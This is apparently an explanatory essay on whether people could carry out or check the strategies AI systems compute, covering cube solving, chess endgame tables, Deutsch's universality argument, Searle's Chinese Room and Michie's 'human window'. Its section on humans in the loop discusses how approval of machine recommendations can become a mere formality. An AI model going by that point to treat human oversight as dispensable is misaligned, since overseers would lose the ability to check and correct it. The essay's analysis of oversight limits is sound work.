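# Whether Humans Could Carry Out the Most Complex Strategies That AI Systems Compute

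## What it would mean to carry out a machine's strategy unaided

Computer programs find strategies that people had not found. In chess, Go and poker they play better than the best professionals, and related methods of search and learning are now used in mathematics, software and science. Could a person or a group of people act on the most complex of these strategies without the machine's help, and if not, could they at least check them? Some writers hold that anyone with enough paper and time can carry out whatever a computer can. Others think that certain strategies exceed both human memory and human calculation, and a few doubt that people could even judge such a strategy on seeing it. Still others think this matters little as long as checking a strategy stays easier than carrying it out. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it arises because "strategy", "carry out"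 and "unaided" can each mean several things.

### Finding, carrying out, checking, understanding

Finding a strategy means coming up with it, carrying it out means acting on it, checking it means establishing that it does what someone claims, and understanding it means knowing why it works. People can have some of these abilities without the others more often than one might expect. The Rubik's Cube is a convenient example because the facts about it are exact.

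To solve a Rubik's Cube, a person turns its six faces until each shows a single colour. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, and Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues (2010), in *God's Number is 20*, proved that none needs more than 20 moves, counting any turn of one face as a move. They split the positions into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each, so that one set would fit in the memory of an ordinary PC. Turning a scrambled cube upside down or replacing it with its mirror image doesn't change how many moves it needs, and they used this fact, with some related savings, to reduce the number of sets to about 56 million. Michael Reid had proved in 1995 that one position requires 20 moves, so for the others they needed only a solution of 20 moves or fewer, which a PC working through a set could find about 500 times as fast as the shortest solution. The calculation would have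 taken a good desktop PC 35 years, but computers at Google finished it in a few weeks.

After a minute with the notation, someone who has never solved a Rubik's Cube can solve a scrambled one by following a computer's list of at most 20 turns, and anyone can see whether it is solved. Competitions depend on solutions being this easy to carry out and check. In the Fewest Moves event under the World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations*, competitors have 60 minutes, paper, pens and up to three cubes of their own, and must write down as short a solution as they can. The judge applies the scramble to a solved cube, then applies the written solution and checks whether the cube is solved again.

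Finding a short solution is harder than carrying one out. The methods that people can memorise usually take more than 40 moves, according to Rokicki and colleagues. With an hour to think, the best competitors find much shorter solutions. The record for the mean of three attempts is 19.33 moves, according to Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. Wong Chong Wen of Singapore set it in March 2026 with solutions of 18, 19 and 21 moves. That is remarkably close to the average shortest solution for a random scramble, which is a little under 18 moves, going by the estimated number of positions at each distance from the solved cube. But his longest solution took more moves than any position requires. Four people share the record for a single solution, 16 moves, according to Guinness World Records' *Fewest moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle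 cube*. Only about 3 percent of positions can be solved in so few moves, so this record also takes a lucky scramble. No person can find the shortest solution for every position, which a desktop PC of 2010 could do in about three seconds per position.

Checking that a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube is easier than checking that no shorter sequence does. Anyone can confirm a 20-move solution by making the moves, but the solved cube doesn't show whether a shorter solution exists. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (2017) proves that, for cubes with n layers to a side, deciding whether a scramble can be solved in at most k moves is NP-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest of those whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, in this case by trying the solution. Nobody knows a method that solves any of these hardest problems quickly in all cases as they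 grow. When the answer is "no", nobody knows a comparably short way to prove it in general.

A correct solution on paper is poor evidence that its writer understands it, or even found it. A cube shop's blog post, *Radomił Baran breaks fewest moves world record*, recounts how another competitor downloaded the scrambles more than a month before the event, found short solutions with online tools, and achieved a mean of 19.67 moves before officials discovered the abuse and banned him for eight years. World Cube Association rules let officials test understanding as well as correctness. An official may ask competitors to explain the purpose of each move in their solution, and disqualifies anyone who cannot. Logicians also separate the two in their notion of an "effective" method, a procedure that a person can follow mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*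 includes the condition that such a method "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from whoever carries it out.

### Plans and strategies

The computer's 20 turns are a plan, a fixed sequence of actions from a known starting point. They will almost certainly not solve a different scramble. A strategy, which AI researchers often call a policy, is a rule that says what to do in every situation that can arise. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon defined a chess strategy as "a process for choosing a move in any given position". The process may involve chance, in which case game theorists call the strategy mixed. For the cube, the strategy of always picking a shortest solution is called God's algorithm. Someone who follows the 20 turns has carried out a plan produced by that strategy, not the strategy itself, and will need the computer again for the next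 scramble.

This hardly matters with a cube, since the cube makes no moves of its own and a new plan is always available before the first turn. It matters more with an opponent, as a discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, illustrates. The post is a partly fictional dialogue about asking an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. One reader proposed replacing the cure with other goals, the first of which was to win a chess game against a grandmaster. Another said that a list of the form "if the grandmaster plays this, play that" would be too large for the oracle to provide, and that the sensible answer would be to open with a particular pawn, "observe the board position, then ask for another plan".

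Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves and that a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side. The list needs only one move for its user at each point, but it must cover every reply, so it would branch into about 24 million lines of play after five replies and about 10^59 after 40. Covering only the replies a particular grandmaster is likely to make would shorten it. But if each reply were 98 percent predictable, the chance of staying on the list for 40 moves would be about 45 percent, and a grandmaster who suspected anything could leave it at once by playing an odd move. The list would shrink to half a page, and become a plan again, only if the oracle could foresee every move the opponent would make.

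Asking the machine again for each move solves the problem of length, but the strategy stays in the machine. The person at the board makes every move without doing any of the reasoning that selects it. This is a difficulty for proposals to build AI systems that only give advice.

A strategy against an opponent can sometimes be written as a short rule instead of a list. Shannon's example is Nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can write the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win by making every count even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column contains a single one. Taking two matches from the first pile leaves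 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even and puts the opponent in a losing position. A child can learn this rule, and it covers every position. Rules also suffice for a few kinds of chess position. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a device that forced checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. Shannon thought that a simple and exact rule for chess as a whole would probably never be found, because the rules of the game are too arbitrary and complicated.

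### Two measures of complexity and three grades of "unaided"

A strategy can be complex because its description is long or because applying it takes a great deal of calculation. Perfect chess can be complex in either way. One perfect strategy can be stated in a few sentences: consider every move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the first move that leads to the best result one can force. A patient reader can understand why this works, but Shannon estimated that carrying it out from the opening position would mean examining about 10^120 variations. He also described a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for every possible position. Using it would only require looking up the position, but it would have roughly 10^43 entries. (Computers have since compiled such dictionaries, called endgame tables, for positions with few pieces.) No one could use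 either method, but people can play Nim perfectly because the rule for doing so is short and takes little calculation.

Here, people carry out a strategy unaided if they do not consult the machine while acting, even if they learned the strategy from it beforehand. The competitor who memorized computer solutions for the cube event would therefore count as unaided, but a player who asks the machine again after each move would not. There are three grades of other help that could be allowed.

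The strictest grade of "unaided" requires one person to carry out the strategy entirely in their head. Blindfolded cube solving comes close. Under World Cube Association rules, competitors study the scrambled cube without making notes, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The second grade allows one person paper and time. This is roughly the standard in the Fewest Moves event and in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an effective method must be one that a human being could carry out "in practice or in principle" with only paper and pencil. Much of the disagreement is about the enormous gap between practice and principle. The third grade allows an organised group, such as a company or a government department, whose members divide the work, keep records and correct one another.

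The answer can change from no to yes depending on which grade is meant. The desktop PC that found a shortest solution for a random cube in three seconds used about 3 × 10^10 cycles across its four processor cores. As a crude estimate, we can count each cycle as one step with a pencil and ignore the large tables such programs keep in memory. No one could do that many steps in their head. One person with paper, at a step a second, would need about a thousand years. A million people who divided the search perfectly and made no mistakes would need about nine hours. But for perfect chess by full search, even if every person alive examined one variation a second, the first move would still take more than 10^100 years.

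### The human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act, approve or be able to intervene before a machine's decision takes effect. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, explains that in machine learning the phrase refers more narrowly to people who label training data, review the cases a model gets wrong, or sign off its outputs. The phrase becomes vague when applied to weapons or autonomous software, so Saxton asks which loop is meant and where the person is in it. A person may approve each action, or only watch with the power to abort ("on the loop"). Someone who shaped the data and the model beforehand has a different kind of influence, and someone with no time to step in is out of the loop.

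People concerned with AI safety care about unaided action because many safeguards put a person in one of these places. Suppose a machine recommends a step that makes sense only as part of a strategy that no person or organisation could carry out. The person who approves the step cannot take over from the machine halfway, but their approval is still useful if they can check the recommendation, as a judge checks a cube solution. If humans can neither carry out the strategy nor check it, the approver has little to go on except the fact that the machine recommended it, and the approval may be a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", and that people rarely ask whether appropriate oversight of a given system is possible at all. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*,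 reports a similar view from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September 2026 wanted reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents a sharper version of the worry in a dialogue. Someone who plans to inspect an oracle's plans and reject the harmful ones must be able to recognize them, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. A commenter objected that the same argument could be made about any task, and that it plainly fails for chess, since chess programs already win without harming anyone. If the objection is right, whether the worry applies to a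 task depends on whether the task is more like chess, where the rules confine the machine to the board, or more like curing cancer, where a plan can affect the rest of the world.

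## The view that people could carry out any strategy, given time and paper

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Rees wondered whether some aspects of reality are beyond human brains in the same way, though intelligent beings elsewhere might understand them.

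Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. If they lack speed or memory, they can make up for it with aids. Paper already holds what people cannot remember and lets them work through what they cannot do in their heads, and computers do more of the same. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch holds that people lack nothing besides speed and memory, because brains and computers are already universal, meaning that each can perform any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If the gap is of some other kind, which no automation could close, then in his view Rees is claiming that part of the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch likens accepting a realm that only superhumans can explain to keeping the myth of Persephone.

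### Computing and understanding

This argument combines the claim that people can perform any computation with the claim that they can understand any explanation. Each claim needs its own support, and the first has much more.

When Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine in 1936, a "computer" was a person who worked with pencil and paper. Turing modelled the machine on that person, as Rule and Piantadosi recall in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025). The machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape, which stands for the paper, and looks up each step in a finite table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of the machine to imitate. Some machines that can do this, called universal machines, have fewer than two dozen rules.

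Another universal system, Rule 110, has instructions short enough to fit on a postcard. A person starts with a row of 0s and 1s and writes a new row beneath it. They write a 1 under each digit that is a 1 or has a 1 immediately to its right, and a 0 under every other digit. The exception is a 1 with a 1 on both sides, which gets a 0. They then repeat the process on each new row, so 00010 becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010. With a suitable starting row and enough further rows, this procedure can perform any computation.

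A program that plays a game is a computation, so a person can work through it by hand. Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a "paper machine", a person following written instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the page are chess moves. Programs that have learned to play consist largely of stored numbers, which someone could copy out, multiply and add. A mixed strategy would also require dice. Given unlimited paper and time, a person could therefore carry out any strategy that a computer can.

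The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi think people are universal in a richer sense, with no theoretical limit on the computations they can devise and analyse as well as execute. They argue this partly because people can learn programming languages and other universal systems and reason about how they behave, which they say would be impossible for a mind that was not itself universal. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because someone can write and understand many short programs without being able to follow every program.

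The paper machine's operator performs the computation without understanding any of it, so the second claim needs its own argument. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on explaining neural networks by their inner workings, treats the second claim as an unproved conjecture. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of another intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools for memory and thought. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important. Both apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term the paper leaves for others to define. The conjecture would fail if machines relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms.

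Deutsch's argument against a gap "of some other kind" does not solve this problem. Rees can accept that every part of the world is explicable and still think that some minds can explain parts of it that ours cannot. Treating that view as a claim that parts of the world are inexplicable assumes that whatever has an explanation has one people can understand, which is the point in dispute.

### Deutsch's answers to Patel

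Deutsch makes a fuller case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, where he separates hardware from software. In his example, someone is born without a specialised part of the brain that is necessary for love or mathematical insight. That part would normally communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals could replace it and give the person the missing ability. If this is right, people could copy any special organ of understanding that an alien had. But the device would be an implant, so the argument assumes much more than pencil and paper.

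Patel, a podcast host, began with differences between people. By his figures, 21 to 24 percent of American adults are at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought that they could learn it in the right circumstances, and that so large a group could not all have defective hardware. He compared them to an English speaker who would like to know Mandarin but not enough to learn it. When his own relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

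Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that twins may share some unknown trait that leads adults to treat them alike without noticing. Patel replied that this trait would have to be invisible to researchers and yet reliably affect how adoptive parents behave. Patel's argument is stronger, but it matters less for machine strategies than for Deutsch's theory of the mind, because a strategy is within human ability if even some people can carry it out.

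Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thought it would be highly immoral to try. If so, chimpanzees have hardware that could run a program for understanding quantum theory, but they lack the program. That weakens Rees's comparison, but it also raises the question of whether people might lack a program that they could not write for themselves.

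Patel said that the universe may contain only a finite amount of usable matter. Deutsch replied that cosmological theories change about once a decade, and that any such limit would come from the universe, not from human brains, and people could still choose what to compute within it. Patel also asked what could falsify the theory that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because the theory is philosophical. He argued that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why, as mathematicians have explained why some propositions are undecidable. Without an explanation, he said, the claim is no better than the suggestion that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago.

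### What humanity could do before the universe ends

A more definite version of the claim is that humanity as a whole could do anything useful that a superintelligent machine could do, within the lifetime of the universe and without first building human-level AI. Chimpanzees will never build aeroplanes or rockets, however long they have, unless they evolve into something cleverer, but people who hold this view see no comparable limit on humanity. In their view, the machine would remember more, think faster and follow many lines of thought at once, so it might finish in a reasonable time mathematics that would take people centuries, but people would eventually finish it too.

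A chimpanzee could not have drawn up the list of human achievements either. Defenders of the view reply that human languages can describe any problem, and that a description too long to remember can be stored. That may be so, but being able to describe a problem does not guarantee being able to solve it, as the open questions in physics show.

The deadline also opens the view to counterexamples. A machine might need much of the universe's lifetime to solve a gigantic version of a problem it is good at, and people, who are slower, would run out of time. One can reply that the machine is merely more efficient, since people can solve smaller problems of the same kind, but that reply drops the deadline from the claim. A planet-sized AI that watched events everywhere at once would be a harder case. It might act on details in distant places that briefly fit together. People would have to delegate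 the watching and pass reports up a chain, and the opportunity could be gone before anyone saw the pattern. More time would not help them, because the strategy has to keep up with events.

### Whether some matters are closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that there are some things humans can never understand. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a matter if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it, and he thinks human minds are closed to how the brain gives rise to consciousness. The answer may be no more difficult in itself than those science has found. But people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and McGinn conjectures that consciousness cannot be understood this way.

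In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply that McGinn confuses having a correct theory with grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can count the faces and edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, though probably none of them can picture one. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, which Richard Feynman said nobody understands. McGinn's report that his head spins when he thinks about mind and brain is weak evidence that nobody will ever have the right theory. Intuition can also improve. According to Boudry and colleagues, experienced quantum physicists often sense that a result is wrong before doing the detailed calculation.

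Boudry and colleagues also fault McGinn for considering one brain at a time and without its tools. No scientist could model the climate in their head, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that its inhabitants, having evolved among slow objects in weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. Humans now understand it, although their biology has changed little since then. McGinn therefore has to show that no possible combination of aids, including those nobody has invented yet, could bring people closer to an answer.

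It would be very hard to show that no combination of aids could ever be enough, but just as hard to show that some combination always will be. Boudry and colleagues do not claim that one always will be, and they accept that one day nobody may be able to understand certain theories. They expect any limit to make each advance harder than the last, without ever forcing progress to stop. But if progress becomes slow enough, it won't help someone who must act on a machine's recommendation by Friday.

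### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, people are not universal machines, because a universal machine needs unlimited tape and the storage in brains and libraries is finite. No computer ever built is universal in this sense either, and both people and computers can add storage when they run out. This limit matters even less for carrying out a particular machine's strategy. A strategy that runs on a real computer fits in that computer's memory, so the amount of paper it requires is also finite, though possibly enormous.

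Rule and Piantadosi show how a limited mind can form more complex thoughts even without paper. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can still form a thought that requires six if it gives each group of three a name and then combines the two names. If each name can stand for five items, a name for a group of groups can cover 25 of the original symbols, and one more level can cover 125. The mind must still remember what all the names mean, and it saves effort only if it can use a group without unpacking it. Chess openings and mathematical definitions work this way, but a strategy made up mostly of exceptions would not.

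### The Chinese Room

Even with enough paper, the understanding may belong to the person and the paper together rather than to the person. The philosopher John Searle made this problem famous with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he does not know. He matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to send out other characters. His answers seem to come from a fluent speaker, but he has no idea what any of it means. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

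Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and walk out of the room, and would still understand no Chinese. But some philosophers think the memorised program might then amount to a second mind in the same head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this idea in which someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, and the replies would not be facts about Searle.

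This dispute does not have to be settled to answer the question of machine strategies, because nearly everyone in it agrees that Searle carries out the program and that he does not understand Chinese. Someone who carried out a chess program in the same way could win games without learning anything about chess. A group might also carry out a program without understanding what it does. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

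Deutsch could fairly answer that Einstein used his pencil differently. Einstein wrote down intermediate results so that he could reread them and think about what they meant. Paper helped him understand, whereas in Searle's room it replaces understanding. Universality guarantees that people can carry out any program on paper, but not that they can use the paper to understand it.

### What people cannot even conceive of

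In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) of the Santa Fe Institute asks whether people lack some basic idea that no amount of paper would supply, just as a paramecium, a single-celled organism, lacks even the idea of a question and cannot understand physics. He observes that all human mathematics and language consist of finite strings of symbols, and he suspects that this reflects the limits of mathematicians more than the nature of reality. Writing and computers have greatly enlarged people's original abilities, but he thinks they may never have added a new kind of ability.

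Wolpert supports this with a statistical argument that he admits is crude. Every other species on Earth lacks the abilities it would need to understand reality fully, so humans probably do too. But this treats humans as a typical species, which Deutsch denies. Wolpert also argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have left people with little more intelligence than they needed to forage on the savanna. By that reasoning, people should not have discovered quantum theory, and Wolpert treats their discovery of it as a puzzle. He thinks the explanation may be that technology and intelligence have reinforced each other.

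He concedes that the argument could undermine itself. His essay is a finite string of symbols, so if such strings cannot capture all of reality, the part they miss might prove him wrong. He does not think this is a reason to reject the argument. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians still trust their theorems.

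Even if Wolpert is right, people could still carry out the strategies of today's AI systems in principle. These systems run on digital computers, so their programs and stored numbers are finite strings of symbols, which people can write down and follow. The idea that makes a strategy work might still be inconceivable to us. People could not follow the same procedure for a machine with what theorists call an oracle, an imaginary component that instantly answers questions no ordinary computer can decide, but nobody knows how to build one.

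### When the aid is a computer

Deutsch counts computers among the aids. He told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. If the aids can include an AI system, the view becomes true by definition, because people can then do whatever the system can do, but it is no longer a claim about people acting unaided.

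A defender of the view can give up the computers, because a person with paper could do everything they do, only more slowly. The claim then depends entirely on how much time people have. Deutsch accepts that people die and that nobody could solve some travelling-salesman problems in the age of the universe. The task in these problems is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10^30 round trips, and checking a billion of them a second would take some ten thousand times the age of the universe. A better method, which finds the best routes through small groups of cities and builds up to larger ones, needs roughly a trillion steps, or about a quarter of an hour at the same speed.

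A universal computer can use either method, and so can a person with enough paper. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers are wrong to leave differences between such methods to engineers once they know that something is computable. Deutsch's argument establishes that a person with paper can, in principle, carry out any strategy that a computer can, but it doesn't establish how long the work would take.

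## The view that some strategies fit neither human memory nor human calculation

People who hold this view accept that a universal machine can run any program, but they think some strategies require more memory and faster calculation than a person is capable of. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers the argument from universality with the example of an ant. He writes that an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, but that no such ant will ever exist.

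### The human window

In *The Creative Computer* (1984), Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI at the University of Edinburgh, estimated the limits of human memory and calculation. He thought a person of 50 can have stored at most about 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte. He also estimated that people make about 18 elementary yes-or-no decisions a second during intellectual work, can keep track of about seven items in short-term memory, and need about two seconds to reach a piece of knowledge in long-term memory. He allowed for errors of around 50 percent.

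Michie thought people calculate too slowly to make up for a small memory by learning a few principles and working out everything else as needed. At 18 discriminations a second for 16 hours a day, a person would make about 2 × 10^10 of them in 50 years. The desktop PC in the Rubik's Cube example took more steps than that to find one shortest solution.

Shannon's dictionary of positions relies on memory, and his full search relies on calculation. Michie thought there was a narrow band between the two where a program needs no more memory or calculation than a person has. He called this band the human window and argued that people can follow a program only if it works inside it. A program that looks everything up gives no reasons for its answers. One that searches could print its whole analysis, but nobody could take in a hundred million positions. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine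 Learning* (2020) later turned the idea into a "cognitive window" with two measurable bounds.

Michie was concerned about supervision. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, where successive rollers squeeze hot slabs into thin sheet and must run at exactly the right speeds. Operators stayed on to override the computer if they suspected a fault. Van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that the operators could not understand what the mill was doing under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when it was running well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

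### Queen against rook

Michie used chess endings to study the problem, including king and queen against king and rook. With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few special positions. Van Emden and Vellino describe four kinds of program that could play this ending.

At one extreme, a strategy can be a table of about 4 million entries that lists the best move for each position. At the other, it can be a short program that searches every line of play to the end, although no computer could finish that search.

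There are also two mixed forms. A programmer can look for features shared by the positions in which a particular move is best, and replace all those entries with a rule to make that move whenever the features are present. Or a chess expert can divide the ending into smaller games, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then uses a few simple tests to choose the smaller game that suits the position, and searches only as far as that game's goal. This greatly shortens the search because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with depth. With 20 possible moves at every turn, one search six turns deep covers 64 million lines, while three searches of two turns each cover 1,200 in total.

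Van Emden and Vellino plot every possible program for the ending as a point on a graph, with memory along one axis and processing steps up the other. They discard any program if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining programs form a frontier, along which a programmer can save steps only by using more memory, and memory only by taking more steps. The frontier curves towards the corner where both are zero, because a program at either end can save a lot on one measure by giving up a little on the other. A searching program speeds up considerably if it stores results it has already worked out, a technique Michie introduced in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* in 1968. A table shrinks considerably under compression, though each entry then takes some work to decode. In both cases, further savings on one measure require larger and larger increases in the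 other. If memory and processing are both scarce, the programs that best economize on the two together are therefore somewhere in the middle, near the mixed forms.

In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1982) had described a similar spectrum from calculation to memory. He wrote that the best compromise depends on "the relative costs of these two commodities", but calculating and memorizing are both very hard for people.

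Van Emden and Vellino describe the human window as the set of programs that people can both understand and execute. The full search is easy to understand, but nobody can follow it through more than a few layers of moves and replies. Anyone could use the table if it were printed like a telephone directory, but it gives moves without explanation, and some may look wrong even to a master. Van Emden and Vellino place both mixed forms in the window.

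The comparison with a telephone directory shows that the answer depends heavily on how strictly "unaided" is defined. At 400 entries to a page, the table would fill about 10,000 pages, so one person with a paper copy could play this ending perfectly. Michie's figures don't rule out memorizing the table either. Each entry takes about 27 bits, 22 for the position and 5 for the move, so the whole table takes about 10^8 bits, or one percent of what he thought a person could store. The obstacle is learning 4 million unrelated facts and recalling them without error. At ten seconds a fact and eight hours a day, learning them would take nearly four years, even if the learner forgot nothing.

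Masters play this ending from general principles instead, and these failed badly in a demonstration at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who had compiled the table, invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try to win with the queen against a program that used it. The program always chose the move that delayed defeat longest. Berliner and Day failed to win in many attempts, though every position they faced was winning. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the program did so repeatedly. The masters wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but they could get no explanation from Thompson or the program.

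Van Emden and Vellino do not report whether a mixed program would have helped. They say that such a program runs quickly on an inexpensive laptop, but that is a much lower standard than running in someone's head. Only an experiment with people could settle the question, like the later test in which the endgame specialist John Roycroft tried to master another ending.

### Building a table from the end

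Nobody could compile such a table by searching forwards from every position. The solution is to start from checkmate and work backwards, which Michie compares to a trick with square roots. Finding a square root is laborious, but squaring is easy, so a schoolchild could square every number likely to come up and then use the list in reverse.

The computer lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with each side to move, and marks those that are already checkmate. It then marks every position from which the attacker can reach a checkmate in one move. Next it marks every position in which all the defender's moves lead to marked positions, because the defender is lost there too, and records how long the defender can hold out. It repeats the last two steps, finding wins in two moves, then three, and so on, until a pass adds nothing new. In any position still unmarked, the attacker cannot force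 a win. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the computer needs the tables for those endings first.

The backward method takes far less work than searching forwards, because many lines of play pass through the same position. It records one answer for each position, whereas a forward search without stored results analyses the position again every time it comes up.

Storing a chess endgame as a table takes memory for every arrangement of the pieces. A table for king and pawn against king that Clarke published in 1977 had 98,304 entries. Each king can stand on 64 squares, and the pawn only has to be counted on 24 because the left and right halves of the board mirror each other. Each additional piece multiplies the number of arrangements by up to 64.

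Tables for conversation would be much larger still. Van Emden and Vellino imagine Searle's Chinese Room as a library that lists a reply for every state a conversation can be in. If 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024 can describe each state, there are 1,024^50, or 2^500, possible descriptions. Most of these are nonsense, so they assume, following Shannon, that language is three-quarters redundant, and divide the number of entries by four to get 2^498. But redundancy of three quarters means that a text needs only a quarter as many bits, so they should have divided the exponent by four instead. That leaves about 2^125, or 4 × 10^37, entries, far fewer than the number of particles in the universe, although they say the library would have more. They are still right that nobody could build it, because at one gram of paper per entry it would weigh as much as 20,000 Suns.

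### Most strategies have no short description

Nim has a short rule that replaces an enormous table, but a counting argument shows that nearly all strategies have no such rule, discovered or not.

A strategy picks one of A possible actions in each of S situations, so there are A^S strategies. In any binary code, there are at most 2^n descriptions of exactly n bits and fewer than 2^(n+1) of at most n bits, and each describes at most one strategy. With ten situations and two actions, for example, there are 1,024 strategies but only 511 descriptions of at most eight bits, counting the empty one. More than half of the strategies therefore need at least nine bits, while listing the ten choices takes ten. In general, such a list takes about S × log₂A bits, and fewer than one strategy in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter.

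Even a tiny game can have an enormous number of strategies. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, has six cards and 288 decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that it has more than 10^86 strategies, not counting those that leave choices to chance. But each of these is a list of 288 choices, which fits on a page and which a determined person could memorise. A strategy with no short description exceeds human memory only if it has to cover a great many situations.

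A more serious weakness is that the counting argument shows only that most strategies lack a short description, and most strategies are terrible. In the queen ending, a typical strategy is a list of 4 million effectively random moves. Very few strategies are worth following, and the argument doesn't show that any of those few lacks a short description. An endgame table certainly has one, because the rules of chess and the backward procedure take up a few pages and together determine every entry.

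### Short to state, long to compute

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure, logical depth, for objects of this kind. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one almost as short. A long record of coin tosses has no short description, but it is shallow because a computer only has to copy it out. An endgame table is deeper because a short program must run for a long time to produce it. The same applies to a neural network that has learned a game by playing against itself. The rules, the learning procedure and the starting point for its random choices may be short, but the obvious way to recover the network's stored numbers from them is to repeat the training.

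Without the machine, a person may find a deep strategy as hard to use as a random one. They can remember its short description but can't work out the moves from it in time, and the full list of moves is too long to remember.

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no rule that is both short and quick to apply can produce perfect chess on ever larger boards. Perfect play on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n, provided that no rule ends long games as draws. Unlike many results of this type, theirs does not depend on an unproved conjecture, such as that P differs from NP. They showed that the enlarged game is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time, and some of those problems provably need exponential time.

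The theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, so it does not settle the 8-by-8 game. For any single size, a program could contain the complete table and find each move with one look-up. The theorem also concerns the hardest positions, which may look nothing like those in real games. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point about travelling-salesman problems. Their worst cases are very hard, yet people have used computers to find exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities. Perfect chess on an ordinary board probably has no rule that a person could learn and apply, but nobody has proved this.

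### What experts can hold in mind

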